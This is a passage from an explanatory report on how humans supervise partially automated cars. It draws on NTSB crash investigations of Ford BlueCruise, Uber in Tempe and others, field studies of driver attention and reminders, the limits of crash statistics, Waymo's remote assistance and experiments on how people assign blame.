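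Better automatic braking would help, at least in newer cars. A federal standard that applies to most new vehicles from September 2029 requires automatic emergency braking to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, by day and in the dark. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the system only has to activate. The NTSB calculated that if a car travelling at 74 mph began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39. If the Philadelphia car had been within the speed limit and had met the new standard, its automatic braking alone should have prevented the crash.

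### How the monitoring system rated both drivers attentive

In the last five seconds of each trip, Ford's monitoring system classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence in San Antonio and high confidence in Philadelphia.

In the San Antonio crash, the system did not add up the time the driver spent looking away. It started a timer when he looked away and reset it when he looked back, however briefly, so someone who spent most of the time looking at the screen could appear attentive as long as he kept glancing up. Each of the driver's last three looks at the screen was within the two-second maximum that US guidelines recommend for in-car devices, but looking away repeatedly was dangerous.

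In the Philadelphia crash, the system estimated that the driver's gaze was directed forward, but it could not identify what she was looking at. An image from the driver-facing camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark object that resembles a phone. When investigators had a volunteer look at a phone in the same posture in a similar car, the system recorded that he was watching the road. They could not examine the driver's phone, so they describe her use of it as likely.

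Ford had also designed the system to detect only distraction. A separate feature detects drowsiness from the way a person steers, so it doesn't work during hands-free driving. In that mode, the car did not check whether the driver was drunk or sleepy.

The NTSB still considers a camera an improvement on sensing small pulls on the steering wheel. In a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes the automation was on. European safety ratings show that camera systems can do better than Ford's did. To earn a top rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, a car must warn a driver who looks away for 3 seconds, while Ford's system allowed 5. The car must also detect phone use and count repeated glances away from the road, including those that add up to 10 seconds out of 30. The driver has to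 look at the road for 2 seconds to clear the count.

Under those rules, the San Antonio driver would have received his last long-glance alert at least two seconds earlier, when the car was at least 67 metres further from the Honda. He might still not have reacted to the Honda, given that many of Victor and colleagues' test-track drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at.

### Probable causes and recommendations

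The NTSB gives each crash a probable cause and contributing factors. In San Antonio, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation screen. The distraction stemmed from overreliance on the automation. The Honda's position in the lane and the car's inability to detect and respond to it contributed to the crash. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone, stemming from overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. Her speed and Ford's poor integration of its speed-limiting feature with BlueCruise also contributed.

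That feature can hold the car to a set margin above the speed limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it and could set the margin as high as 20 mph. Even with the feature on, the car could have entered the 45 mph zone at 65 mph.

The evidence for overreliance is better in San Antonio than in Philadelphia. A driver who looks away for five to eight seconds at a time at 75 mph is surely counting on the car to steer. In Philadelphia investigators could not establish how well the driver knew BlueCruise, and drunk drivers crash without any automation. The monitoring failures appear in neither probable cause, although they are among the formal findings and account for two of the six new recommendations:

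- **To Ford:** make the monitoring system count accumulated short distractions, distinguish the road from an object in front of it, and give alerts often enough to limit the time spent looking away. Keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and set speed margins that reflect what the system can handle.
- **To the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator:** require similar monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2. Require those cars to record what the automation was doing before a crash and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.
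- **To the US Department of Transportation:** issue guidelines for partial automation, covering maximum speeds and designs that keep the driver engaged.

The board also repeated an earlier call for all new cars to have technology that can detect a drunk driver and prevent or limit driving. Congress had told the department to issue a rule on this by November 2024, but the department missed the deadline.

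The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford and the two government bodies to reply within 90 days. During the investigation, Ford had defended its handling of stationary vehicles, saying that it had to balance missed hazards against false braking and that it believed the rest of the industry took the same approach. Government bodies have been slow to act on similar advice. The NTSB first asked for better crash data from automated cars in 2017, after the Williston crash. NHTSA planned to propose a rule on the subject in 2024 but dropped the plan in 2025.

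### Tempe: a trained operator with no automatic backup

In the best-known crash of this kind, the supervisor was paid to watch the road. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the crash happened at 9:58 p.m. on a dry road lit by street lights.

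The car detected Herzberg early enough but did not work out what she was:

1. **5.6 seconds before impact**, the sensors detected her. The software tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the passage of the report that Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes. It kept changing its label for her, and each time, as *Blind Spot*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, explains, it discarded the record of her movement.
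2. **1.5 seconds before impact**, she was partly in the car's lane. The software treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer round her.
3. **1.2 seconds before impact**, the software recognised that a collision was imminent, as Smart Cities Dive reported. The car was travelling at about 40 mph.
4. **About 0.2 seconds before impact**, an alert told the operator that the car was starting a controlled slowdown. She grabbed the wheel.

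The car did not brake hard at the third step because Uber's developers had disabled the software's emergency braking and steering, which had behaved erratically. Streetsblog reported that Uber confirmed it had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, because that braking was not compatible with Uber's self-driving system at the time.

Hard braking could still have made a large difference. A car at 40 mph travels about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. Assuming a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is less than a good car can achieve on a dry road, the impact speed would have fallen to about 19 mph. Uber relied on the operator to brake hard but had not arranged for the car to alert her in time.

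Fortune (2019) reported that the Uber operator was watching a video on a mobile device. Footage from inside the car showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it named included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against their complacency.

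Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A second operator might have noticed Herzberg, or noticed that the first was looking at a phone. Uber later acknowledged that it had underestimated how hard the operator's job was. Its test division also had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan, according to Fortune.

Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If so, the car's sensors had collected enough data to avoid her, and better software could have done so without a human. But a company's simulation of a crash it already knows about is a fairly easy test.

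Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Some critics see her as a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled.

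### Anhui: a prompt driver and too little time

An attentive driver could probably have helped in the crashes above. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, hit a concrete barrier at night on an expressway in the Chinese province of Anhui, where roadworks had closed its lane. Three people died. A few days later, Xiaomi published a timeline of the crash based on data the car had transmitted.

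The car was travelling at 116 km/h under partial automation. At 22:44:24 it warned of an obstacle and began to slow. One second later the driver had taken over, turning the wheel and pressing the brake pedal about 30% of the way. The car hit the barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, two to four seconds after the warning. Its last confirmed speed before impact was about 97 km/h.

Taking over in one second is fast, less than half the baseline estimate in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. But a car at 116 km/h travels 32 metres in that second and then needs about 56 metres to stop under full braking, 88 metres in all. At the speeds in Xiaomi's timeline, the car would cover roughly 60 to 120 metres in two to four seconds. At the lower end of that range, nobody who waited for the warning could have stopped in time. At the upper end, a driver who braked fully straight after taking over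 might have managed it, but one second after the takeover the brake pedal was still less than halfway down.

The timeline comes from the manufacturer, which has an interest in showing that its car gave a warning. It also does not show whether the driver was watching the road before the warning. If not, inattention explains part of the apparent lack of time. However, the driver responded quickly to the warning, and a better driver monitoring system could not have made it come earlier.

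A warning can come late because the car does not detect that its cameras' view is degraded. In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, into about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency is examining whether the system can detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. Drivers can see fog but not how much it has degraded the car's view, and if the system carries on normally, they have little reason to suspect a problem.

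### Katy: the driver's foot on the accelerator

Human intervention can also defeat the automation. The NTSB found that the driver of a Tesla that crashed in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 had overridden the car's system by pressing the accelerator.

A Level 2 car yields to driver input immediately and generally cannot detect whether that input is deliberate. Drivers of the Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia could similarly override emergency braking by steering or pressing the accelerator, and the cars' software recorded whether they had. Making overrides harder would prevent some mistakes but also hinder a driver who accelerates to escape a lorry closing in from behind.

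The phrase "the automation was on" can mislead, because a driver may switch a system on, override part of it for a few seconds and crash during those seconds. Without a record of pedal use, an investigator could easily blame the software for something the driver did, or the reverse.

### What failed in each case

| What failed | Evidence from the crashes |
|---|---|
| Detection | San Antonio: the car identified no hazard. Philadelphia: it detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact. Tempe: it detected Herzberg after 5.6 seconds' notice but misclassified her |
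| Warning | San Antonio: alerts about the driver's gaze, none about the Honda. Philadelphia and Tempe: a warning in the last 0.2 seconds at best |
| Attention | San Antonio: navigation screen. Philadelphia: alcohol and probably a phone. Tempe: a phone |
| Time | Anhui: the driver acted within about a second of the warning, and the car still hit the barrier |
| The human's own action | Katy: the driver's accelerator press overrode the system |

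In San Antonio, Philadelphia and Tempe, the first three failures occurred together. They are connected because a car that has not detected or identified an obstacle cannot warn a driver who has stopped watching. The drivers should have been watching, but the designers had reason to expect that some would not be, since every earlier NTSB investigation of a Level 2 crash had also found inattention or distraction caused by overreliance.

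The remedies also differ. Stricter monitoring might have helped the driver in San Antonio and the operator in Tempe. Alcohol detection might have kept the Philadelphia driver off the road. In Anhui, the car needed to detect the barrier sooner or approach the roadworks more slowly. The Katy crash raises the question of how a car should treat driver input.

### Successful interventions leave no file

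Crash files record only the hazards that both the car and the driver failed to handle. Suppose that two fleets of cars each miss 1,000 hazards in a year. Drivers in the first fleet catch 990 of them, leaving 10 crashes, and drivers in the second catch 900, leaving 100. An investigator who opens one file from either fleet will find much the same thing, a car that did not brake and a driver who did not step in. The file does not show whether drivers in that fleet miss 1% or 10% of the hazards left to them. Nobody can therefore work out from crash files how often humans fail as a fallback, which is the miss rate *m* in the formula based on Koopman and Osyk's argument.

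Counting crashes does not solve the problem, because manufacturers differ in how they learn about them. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was on in the 30 seconds beforehand. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford reported 35, but this gap reflects differences in reporting more than in safety. Tesla's cars usually send crash data to the company automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators called about it.

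Comparing crash rates across groups of cars avoids part of this problem, because crashes that drivers prevent lower the rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, compared Nissans and BMWs with partial automation to similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The NTSB reports that the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. Those cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may perform differently. The comparison also cannot separate hazards that the automation handled from those that the driver handled.

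Some successful interventions leave a record. The monitoring unit in the two Fords saves several seconds of data when the driver brakes suddenly with BlueCruise on or when an airbag goes off. But investigators needed Ford's help and a tool that is not commercially available to read the data, and nobody does this when a driver looks up and brakes in time to avoid a crash.

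## How drivers and remote staff intervene in everyday use

Crash records don't include the times a driver looked up, braked and avoided a crash. To study everyday use, researchers lend people cars fitted with cameras, or install cameras in cars the participants already own, then code the video for where drivers look and what they do with their hands. Coding is slow and most samples have between 10 and 30 people, so these studies can measure attention but not crash risk.

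### Where drivers look while the car steers

Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, recorded ten people who drove a Tesla Model S for a week. The drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road. With partial automation on, they made longer single glances away, and their longest clusters of glances added up to more time off the road. Gaspar and Carney concluded that drivers may be more willing to take an occasional very long look away from the road. The average share of time spent looking at the road can stay high despite these long looks, during which a driver can fail to notice a car ahead stopping.

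In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) studied 290 non-emergency occasions when drivers switched off Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. Before switching it off, drivers looked at the road less than they did afterwards and made fewer of the off-road glances that help with driving. Most of their glances away went down or to the centre of the dashboard for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of those lasted more than two seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 67 metres. Drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer between glances away.

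The same team recorded 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing motorways for *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021). As soon as the owners switched Autopilot on, glances down and to the centre of the dashboard rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Boredom would take longer to reduce attention. Either these owners treated the automation as permission to do something else, or they already wanted to and switched it on for that purpose. The recordings can't separate these explanations because the owners chose when to use Autopilot, and the same doubt applies to every study in which drivers choose when to use the automation.

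Two other studies found less to worry about. *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems* followed 16 owners who used Autopilot daily, and reported off-road glances "somewhat similar" to those in manual driving. But the study lasted only three days, and drivers may have behaved better because a new camera was recording them. In the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, drivers in an experiment showed a higher workload with partial automation than without it, which may mean that they were paying more attention. They were also being tested, which gave them a reason to stay attentive. The result fits the earlier finding that automation can improve awareness when drivers have such a reason, but it is weak evidence about everyday driving.

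### Four weeks with a Volvo

For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed but requires hands on the wheel. At first, the volunteers were about as attentive with Pilot Assist as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to be handling electronics or to have both hands off the wheel, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) summary *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were no more disengaged when using adaptive cruise control alone, which leaves the steering to the driver, than when driving manually.

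*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to 29 drivers in three groups. It was published in 2025 as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. Group A's data overlap with those of the earlier study, so only groups B and C are new evidence. Analysts coded the share of time on motorways and similar roads that each driver spent on "visual-manual" activities, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

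| Group | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, first and second fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled between the first fortnight and the second, as one would expect if trust grows with each uneventful trip. However, the last column gives reason for caution. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving by ten people, or roughly nine minutes of distraction. Nearly all of that was eating, grooming and similar activities, and a few long episodes could account for much of it. Group A's increase was not statistically significant.

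The IIHS overstated the result in its press summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), by saying that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. For groups A and B, this was true only in the second fortnight. Over the whole month, weighted by hours, both groups were distracted about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist, compared with 14% for group A and 12% for group B in manual driving.

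Group C provides the strongest evidence of a problem. Its drivers used Pilot Assist for 26 hours and were distracted about a third of the time from the start. The group differed from the others in at least three ways. The researchers recruited people who drove more on motorways, Volvo had updated the software twice, and the training emphasised the system's benefits, whereas the earlier groups heard more about its limitations. Reagan and colleagues suggest that frequent use on roads where the system works well may explain the early distraction. The training could also explain it, and this trial did not separate the two effects.

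Hands-free driving was rare in all three groups. Reagan told Automotive Fleet that drivers in the first study became more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving, a multiple that is large mainly because they hardly ever let go when driving manually. In the later analysis, drivers in group A had their hands off the wheel 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight, and those in group B almost never did.

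### Reminders move hands more than eyes

Reminders to hold the wheel ought to limit all this. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, tested whether they do, by lending a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. The car sensed whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly, and otherwise responded in stages:

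1. A small icon, a line of text and a flashing blue light appeared on the central screen, with no sound.
2. If the driver did nothing for up to 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car beeped, then beeped again.
3. If that failed too, the car sounded a continuous alarm, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the first stage. Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders became 26% more frequent and escalations 64% less frequent, because drivers had learned how long they could ignore a reminder before the car made a noise.

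When drivers had both hands off the wheel, they put one back an average of 2.6 seconds after a reminder began. In 37% of cases they let go again within ten seconds after the reminder ended, and they did so faster as the month went on. In about half of the first-stage reminders, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Such frequent false reminders teach drivers to nudge the wheel, which doesn't mean they are watching the road.

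First-stage reminders drew drivers' eyes away from the road and did not make them more attentive afterwards. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. The reminder, which lasted about three seconds on average, appeared on the central screen, so drivers looked at the screen.

Over the month, glances at the screen around these reminders fell by 8 percentage points, while glances elsewhere in the car, such as at the driver's lap or the seat behind, rose by 9. Total time looking at the road therefore can't have changed much. Mueller and colleagues examined only the seconds around reminders, so they cannot say whether attention declined over whole trips. They also lacked usable glance data for about a third of the reminders, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

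The lockout seems to have worked better as a deterrent. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. But 12 of the 16 lockouts happened to one driver, so the decline mostly reflects one person learning slowly. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, sometimes two seconds later. They may not have understood what had happened.

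Newer cars use a camera to monitor the driver's face, which should be harder to satisfy with a nudge, although Ford's camera failed in the ways already described. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) studied 14 people who each spent a month driving a Cadillac with General Motors' camera-based system, Super Cruise. The system switched itself off 265 times in 5,514 miles, or about once every 21 miles. At motorway speeds, a driver would have to resume control roughly every 20 minutes, whereas the owner of a Level 3 car might go months between surprises. Drivers looked at the road less after these handovers, perhaps because they were checking the instruments to see what the car was doing.

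### What owners think their cars can do

Drivers who look away may be careless, but IIHS surveys suggest that many believe the car can cope. According to Mueller and colleagues, who cite this work, when the automation is on, drivers do more things they shouldn't and believe that doing them is safer. Many regular users find reminders only mildly annoying but dislike lockouts far more. Many owners misunderstand lockouts, including people whose own cars have them.

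Carmakers found similar misunderstandings before they sold the systems. In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* described confidential Ford research from 2018 and 2019. Ford first had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise near Grand Rapids, Michigan. One in four wrongly believed that if the steering failed and the car left its lane, Super Cruise would bring it back. Eighty percent missed the first warning to take the wheel, a flashing green light, but noticed later warnings.

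In 2019 Ford tested the system that later became BlueCruise on a Californian highway. Sixty percent of the drivers held the wrong belief about drifting out of the lane, and more than half pressed the wrong button for adaptive cruise control. When Ford simulated an event that required the driver to take over, 10% did not respond to the first warnings.

Ford told the Journal that it improved the graphics and messages before launch, that nearly everyone in pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one session, and that it has seen no sign of confusion since. GM said the 2018 results do not reflect its current system. These are fair points about old prototypes, but a quiz after one session only measures what people know at that point. The Volvo and Tesla volunteers each had about 90 minutes of individual training, some of it on the road, which is probably more than most buyers get.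 Many of them still looked away or let go of the wheel once they were on their own.

A crash in Toledo, Ohio, in May 2025 shows how hard it can be to find out what a driver believed. A pickup left an exit ramp and rolled over. The driver blamed a cruise-control malfunction, and his wife, a Ford engineer, reported that he had tried and failed to switch off BlueCruise. Ford later told NHTSA that the truck's data showed that cruise control was already off and the accelerator was fully pressed. If Ford is right, the driver had been in sole control for at least 20 seconds without knowing it.

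### A billion hands-free miles

Ford mainly responds to such stories by citing the number of miles driven hands-free. Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* reported that the company passed one billion in autumn 2026, five years after launch. In February, when the total was more than half a billion, The Wall Street Journal counted 32 crashes that Ford had reported since 2021 in which its automation was suspected to be on. Three of them were fatal.

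Dividing one number by the other and comparing the result with the national average can be misleading. Goodall's figures for the United States in 2009, used earlier, can illustrate this.

| | Ford's automation, to February 2026 | All US driving, 2009 | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash | 15.6 million | 158,000 | 99 times |
| Miles per fatal crash | 167 million | 65 million | 2.6 times |

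The two rows cannot both be right, because a driving aid that prevented 99% of all crashes would prevent more than about 60% of fatal ones. They probably differ because the national figure includes many minor crashes, while Ford's count covers mainly crashes serious enough for the law to require a report, and only those Ford knew about.

The row for fatal crashes is based on only three crashes. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is 0.6 to 8.8. That corresponds to between 57 million and 800 million miles per fatal crash, a range that includes the national figure.

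Even with perfect counts, the comparison would flatter Ford, because BlueCruise works hands-free only on certain highways. Mueller and colleagues note that limited-access highways have the lowest fatal crash rates of any driving environment, and they carry about a third of American miles. Suppose, for simplicity, that the fatal crash rate on them is *r* per mile and on other roads 2*r*. The national average is then

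(1/3) · r + (2/3) · 2r = 5r/3

A system exactly as dangerous as ordinary highway driving would have a rate of *r* and would appear 40% safer than average, even though it prevented no deaths.

The cars differ too. Every BlueCruise car dates from 2021 or later and has features such as automatic emergency braking, while the national average includes 15-year-old cars without them. The drivers may also differ from the average, since a BlueCruise subscription costs $495 a year after the free trial. And drivers choose when to use the system, so if someone switches it off in heavy rain, those dangerous miles count toward everyone else's total instead of Ford's.

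Some errors make Ford's crash rate look too high. The 32 crashes are those in which any form of Ford's automation, including hands-on features, was suspected to be on, whereas the half-billion miles are only hands-free. Of the roughly 2,000 complaints NHTSA received about Ford's driver assistance, about three dozen involved crashes, and Ford says only nine of those involved hands-free BlueCruise. Dividing the February crash count by the autumn mileage would instead make the rate look too low, halving it by leaving out several months of crashes.

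The main problem is that a human was supervising all of those miles. Like the Google test miles discussed earlier, the billion miles reflect the combined performance of BlueCruise and its drivers. The record would look the same whether the car made almost no mistakes or made thousands and people caught nearly all of them. According to the Journal, Ford defends its technology as safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention", but the drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia were not paying attention. A useful comparison would cover the same models on the same highways with the automation on and off, and would include inattentive drivers.

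### What insurance claims can detect

Insurers' records cover far more cars than any camera study and include many crashes too minor to appear in regulators' data. Reagan and colleagues cite repeated findings that crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking reduce crashes. Some of these findings come from the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses insurance claims. But the IIHS comparison of Nissans and BMWs did not find lower crash rates for cars that had partial automation in addition to crash-avoidance features.

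That is weaker evidence against partial automation than it sounds, because people use it for so little of their driving. In the Volvo trial, Pilot Assist was on for about 23% of the time on limited-access roads. If such roads carry a third of all miles, and drivers use the system mostly there, it is on for around 8% of miles:

0.23 × 1/3 ≈ 0.08

If partial automation halved the crash rate during the miles it was in use, and crashes were spread evenly over all miles, total crashes would fall by about 4%. If it doubled the crash rate, they would rise by about 8%. Ordinary differences between owners could easily hide either change from an analyst comparing two sets of cars. Insurance claims also generally don't show whether the automation was on at the time. They are good evidence that partial automation has not produced a large overall benefit like that of emergency braking, but poor evidence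 about whether it is dangerous while in use.

### Advice from a remote office

Robotaxis have no driver on board, and Waymo, which runs the largest American service, says its remote staff do not drive the cars either. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the staff do not watch any vehicle continuously. When a car's software cannot resolve a situation, it sends a specific question to a staff member, whose answer it can use or reject.

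Waymo published figures on its remote staff in February 2026 after questions from Senator Edward Markey. About 70 are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that they work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. A separate team, based only in the United States, handles collisions and emergencies and can move a stopped car remotely. Waymo said it had never done this on American roads, according to Interaksyon's report of the same story (2026).

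Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars send requests for help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven refused to answer. The rate can't be worked out from Waymo's other figures. Its cars cover over four million miles a week and its staff work about 11,800 hours (70 people at all hours), or one hour for roughly every 340 miles. If each answer took one minute, the staff could handle a request every six miles, but requests might also be so rare that the staff are idle most of the day.

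The Senate report discusses delay at length. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters a good deal to someone steering it by video. Delay matters much less to someone telling a stationary car that the object in its lane is a bag, since reading the scene already takes them seconds. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no comparable threshold for advice. Tesla differs in that its remote staff may drive a car at up to 10 mph, and it gave the senator no figures for delay.

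Remote staff don't have to keep watch through uneventful hours, which is the main difficulty for the person behind the wheel, and each request they receive includes a question. But they see only the situations for which the car requests help. If a Waymo fails to detect an obstacle, or misjudges one with high confidence, it sends no request, so remote assistance doesn't protect against these failures. Like the plant operator who has to take over suddenly, remote staff also start without knowing what happened in the last few minutes.

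Remote assistants can also be wrong. Markey's office describes an incident, which the NTSB investigated, in which a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo and the other companies had told the senator that their cars would disregard dangerous advice, but this one did not. The report raises the possibility that the assistant had no American driving licence, which Waymo does not require of its staff abroad, or was looking at outdated images, but it doesn't establish either.

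The incident also weakens the distinction between advising and driving, because the assistant never touched the steering but their answer determined whether the car went past children getting on a bus. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) claims that all robotaxis have remote drivers. That stretches the engineering definition, under which the software is still driving. Koopman's more useful point is that regulators should judge the safety of the robotaxi and its assistant together, as he and Osyk had argued for test cars and their supervisors.

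### When too many cars ask at once

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a human that it is safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo acknowledges that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the resulting delays added to congestion.

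Delays can grow abruptly once requests exceed what staff can handle. If 70 people each clear one request a minute and cars send 60 a minute, hardly any car waits. If a blackout raises that to 100, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are standing still, and the last of them has more than four minutes to wait. Waymo reports that its procedure had coped with smaller outages, as one would expect if requests stayed within capacity. Average workload is therefore a poor guide to how many staff a fleet needs, because one event can make hundreds of cars request help at once.

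Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to release them in a particular order, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. That is difficult if each assistant deals with one car's question at a time.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the disruption an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble. The company eventually paused the service and directed the cars to pull over so it could return them to their depots in waves. It has since been changing the software to recognise a regional power cut and proceed more decisively at dark junctions, so the cars ask remote staff for confirmation less often. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small.

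## Whom people blame and which decisions they will leave to a car

People who hear about a crash usually judge who was at fault from a short news report. Their judgments matter because some will sit on juries and many more will vote or buy cars. Psychologists study these judgments by describing invented crashes to volunteers and asking them to rate how much blame each party deserves.

### Two drivers and a dead pedestrian

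Edmond Awad and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind. They released the first three as *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) and had added two more by 2020. In most of their scenarios, a car has a main driver and a backup driver, who watches and steps in if the main driver makes a mistake. Each driver can be a human or a machine. A machine with a human backup resembles Tesla's Autopilot, and a human with a machine backup resembles Toyota's Guardian, which can override the driver in an emergency.

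The stories end in one of two ways:

- **Bad intervention.** The main driver is on a safe course. The backup driver takes over and swerves into a pedestrian, who dies.
- **Missed intervention.** The main driver is heading for a pedestrian and stays on course. The backup driver could steer into an empty lane but does nothing, and the pedestrian dies.

Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, on 100-point scales. The researchers combined the two ratings in the first three studies and asked only about blame in the last two.

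When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first study, the driver who swerved into the pedestrian was rated about 83 for blame, and the driver who had been on a safe course about 19. Ratings for human and machine drivers differed by about two points, which was not statistically reliable.

When both drivers made a mistake, people blamed the human more than the machine.

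| Study | People in the analysis | What they read | Extra blame for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786, recruited online | Short description | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382, recruited online | Short description | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389, recruited online | Dilemma: hit five people or swerve into one | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375, recruited online | Mock news article | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of US adults | Mock news article | 2.6 points |

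The machine's score depended on its partner. In the first study, a machine main driver scored 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a human, although it had done exactly the same thing in both cases. In the second study, a fully automated car with no backup scored 76, a machine with a human backup scored 60, and a machine acting as the backup scored 49.

The researchers do not know why people blame a machine less when its partner is human. People may prefer to explain an event by someone's choice rather than by a physical cause, and may be unsure which of these a machine's action is. But *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* also reports that people blamed machines substantially in all three of its studies, often as much as humans in similar roles. Readers may instead have assumed that one company built both machines in the two-machine car, and held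 that company responsible for both mistakes. In that case, part of the difference would be reasonable.

### Would juries let carmakers off?

Awad and colleagues conclude that if jurors think like their participants, juries will go too easy on carmakers when both car and driver fail, and carmakers will have too little reason to improve their designs. They therefore suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. They compare the situation to the period before the 1960s, when people blamed crashes on driver error and carmakers largely escaped liability for occupants' injuries. They credit later laws with forcing carmakers to make cars that protected occupants better in a crash.

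The fifth study found the smallest effect, and it is the best guide to juries because its participants resembled the general public. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.9 to 4.3 points. The fourth study used the same mock articles and found a gap four times as large, so the difference probably comes from who took part. The people recruited online for the first three studies had a median age of about 33, compared with 49 for the fifth study's representative sample.

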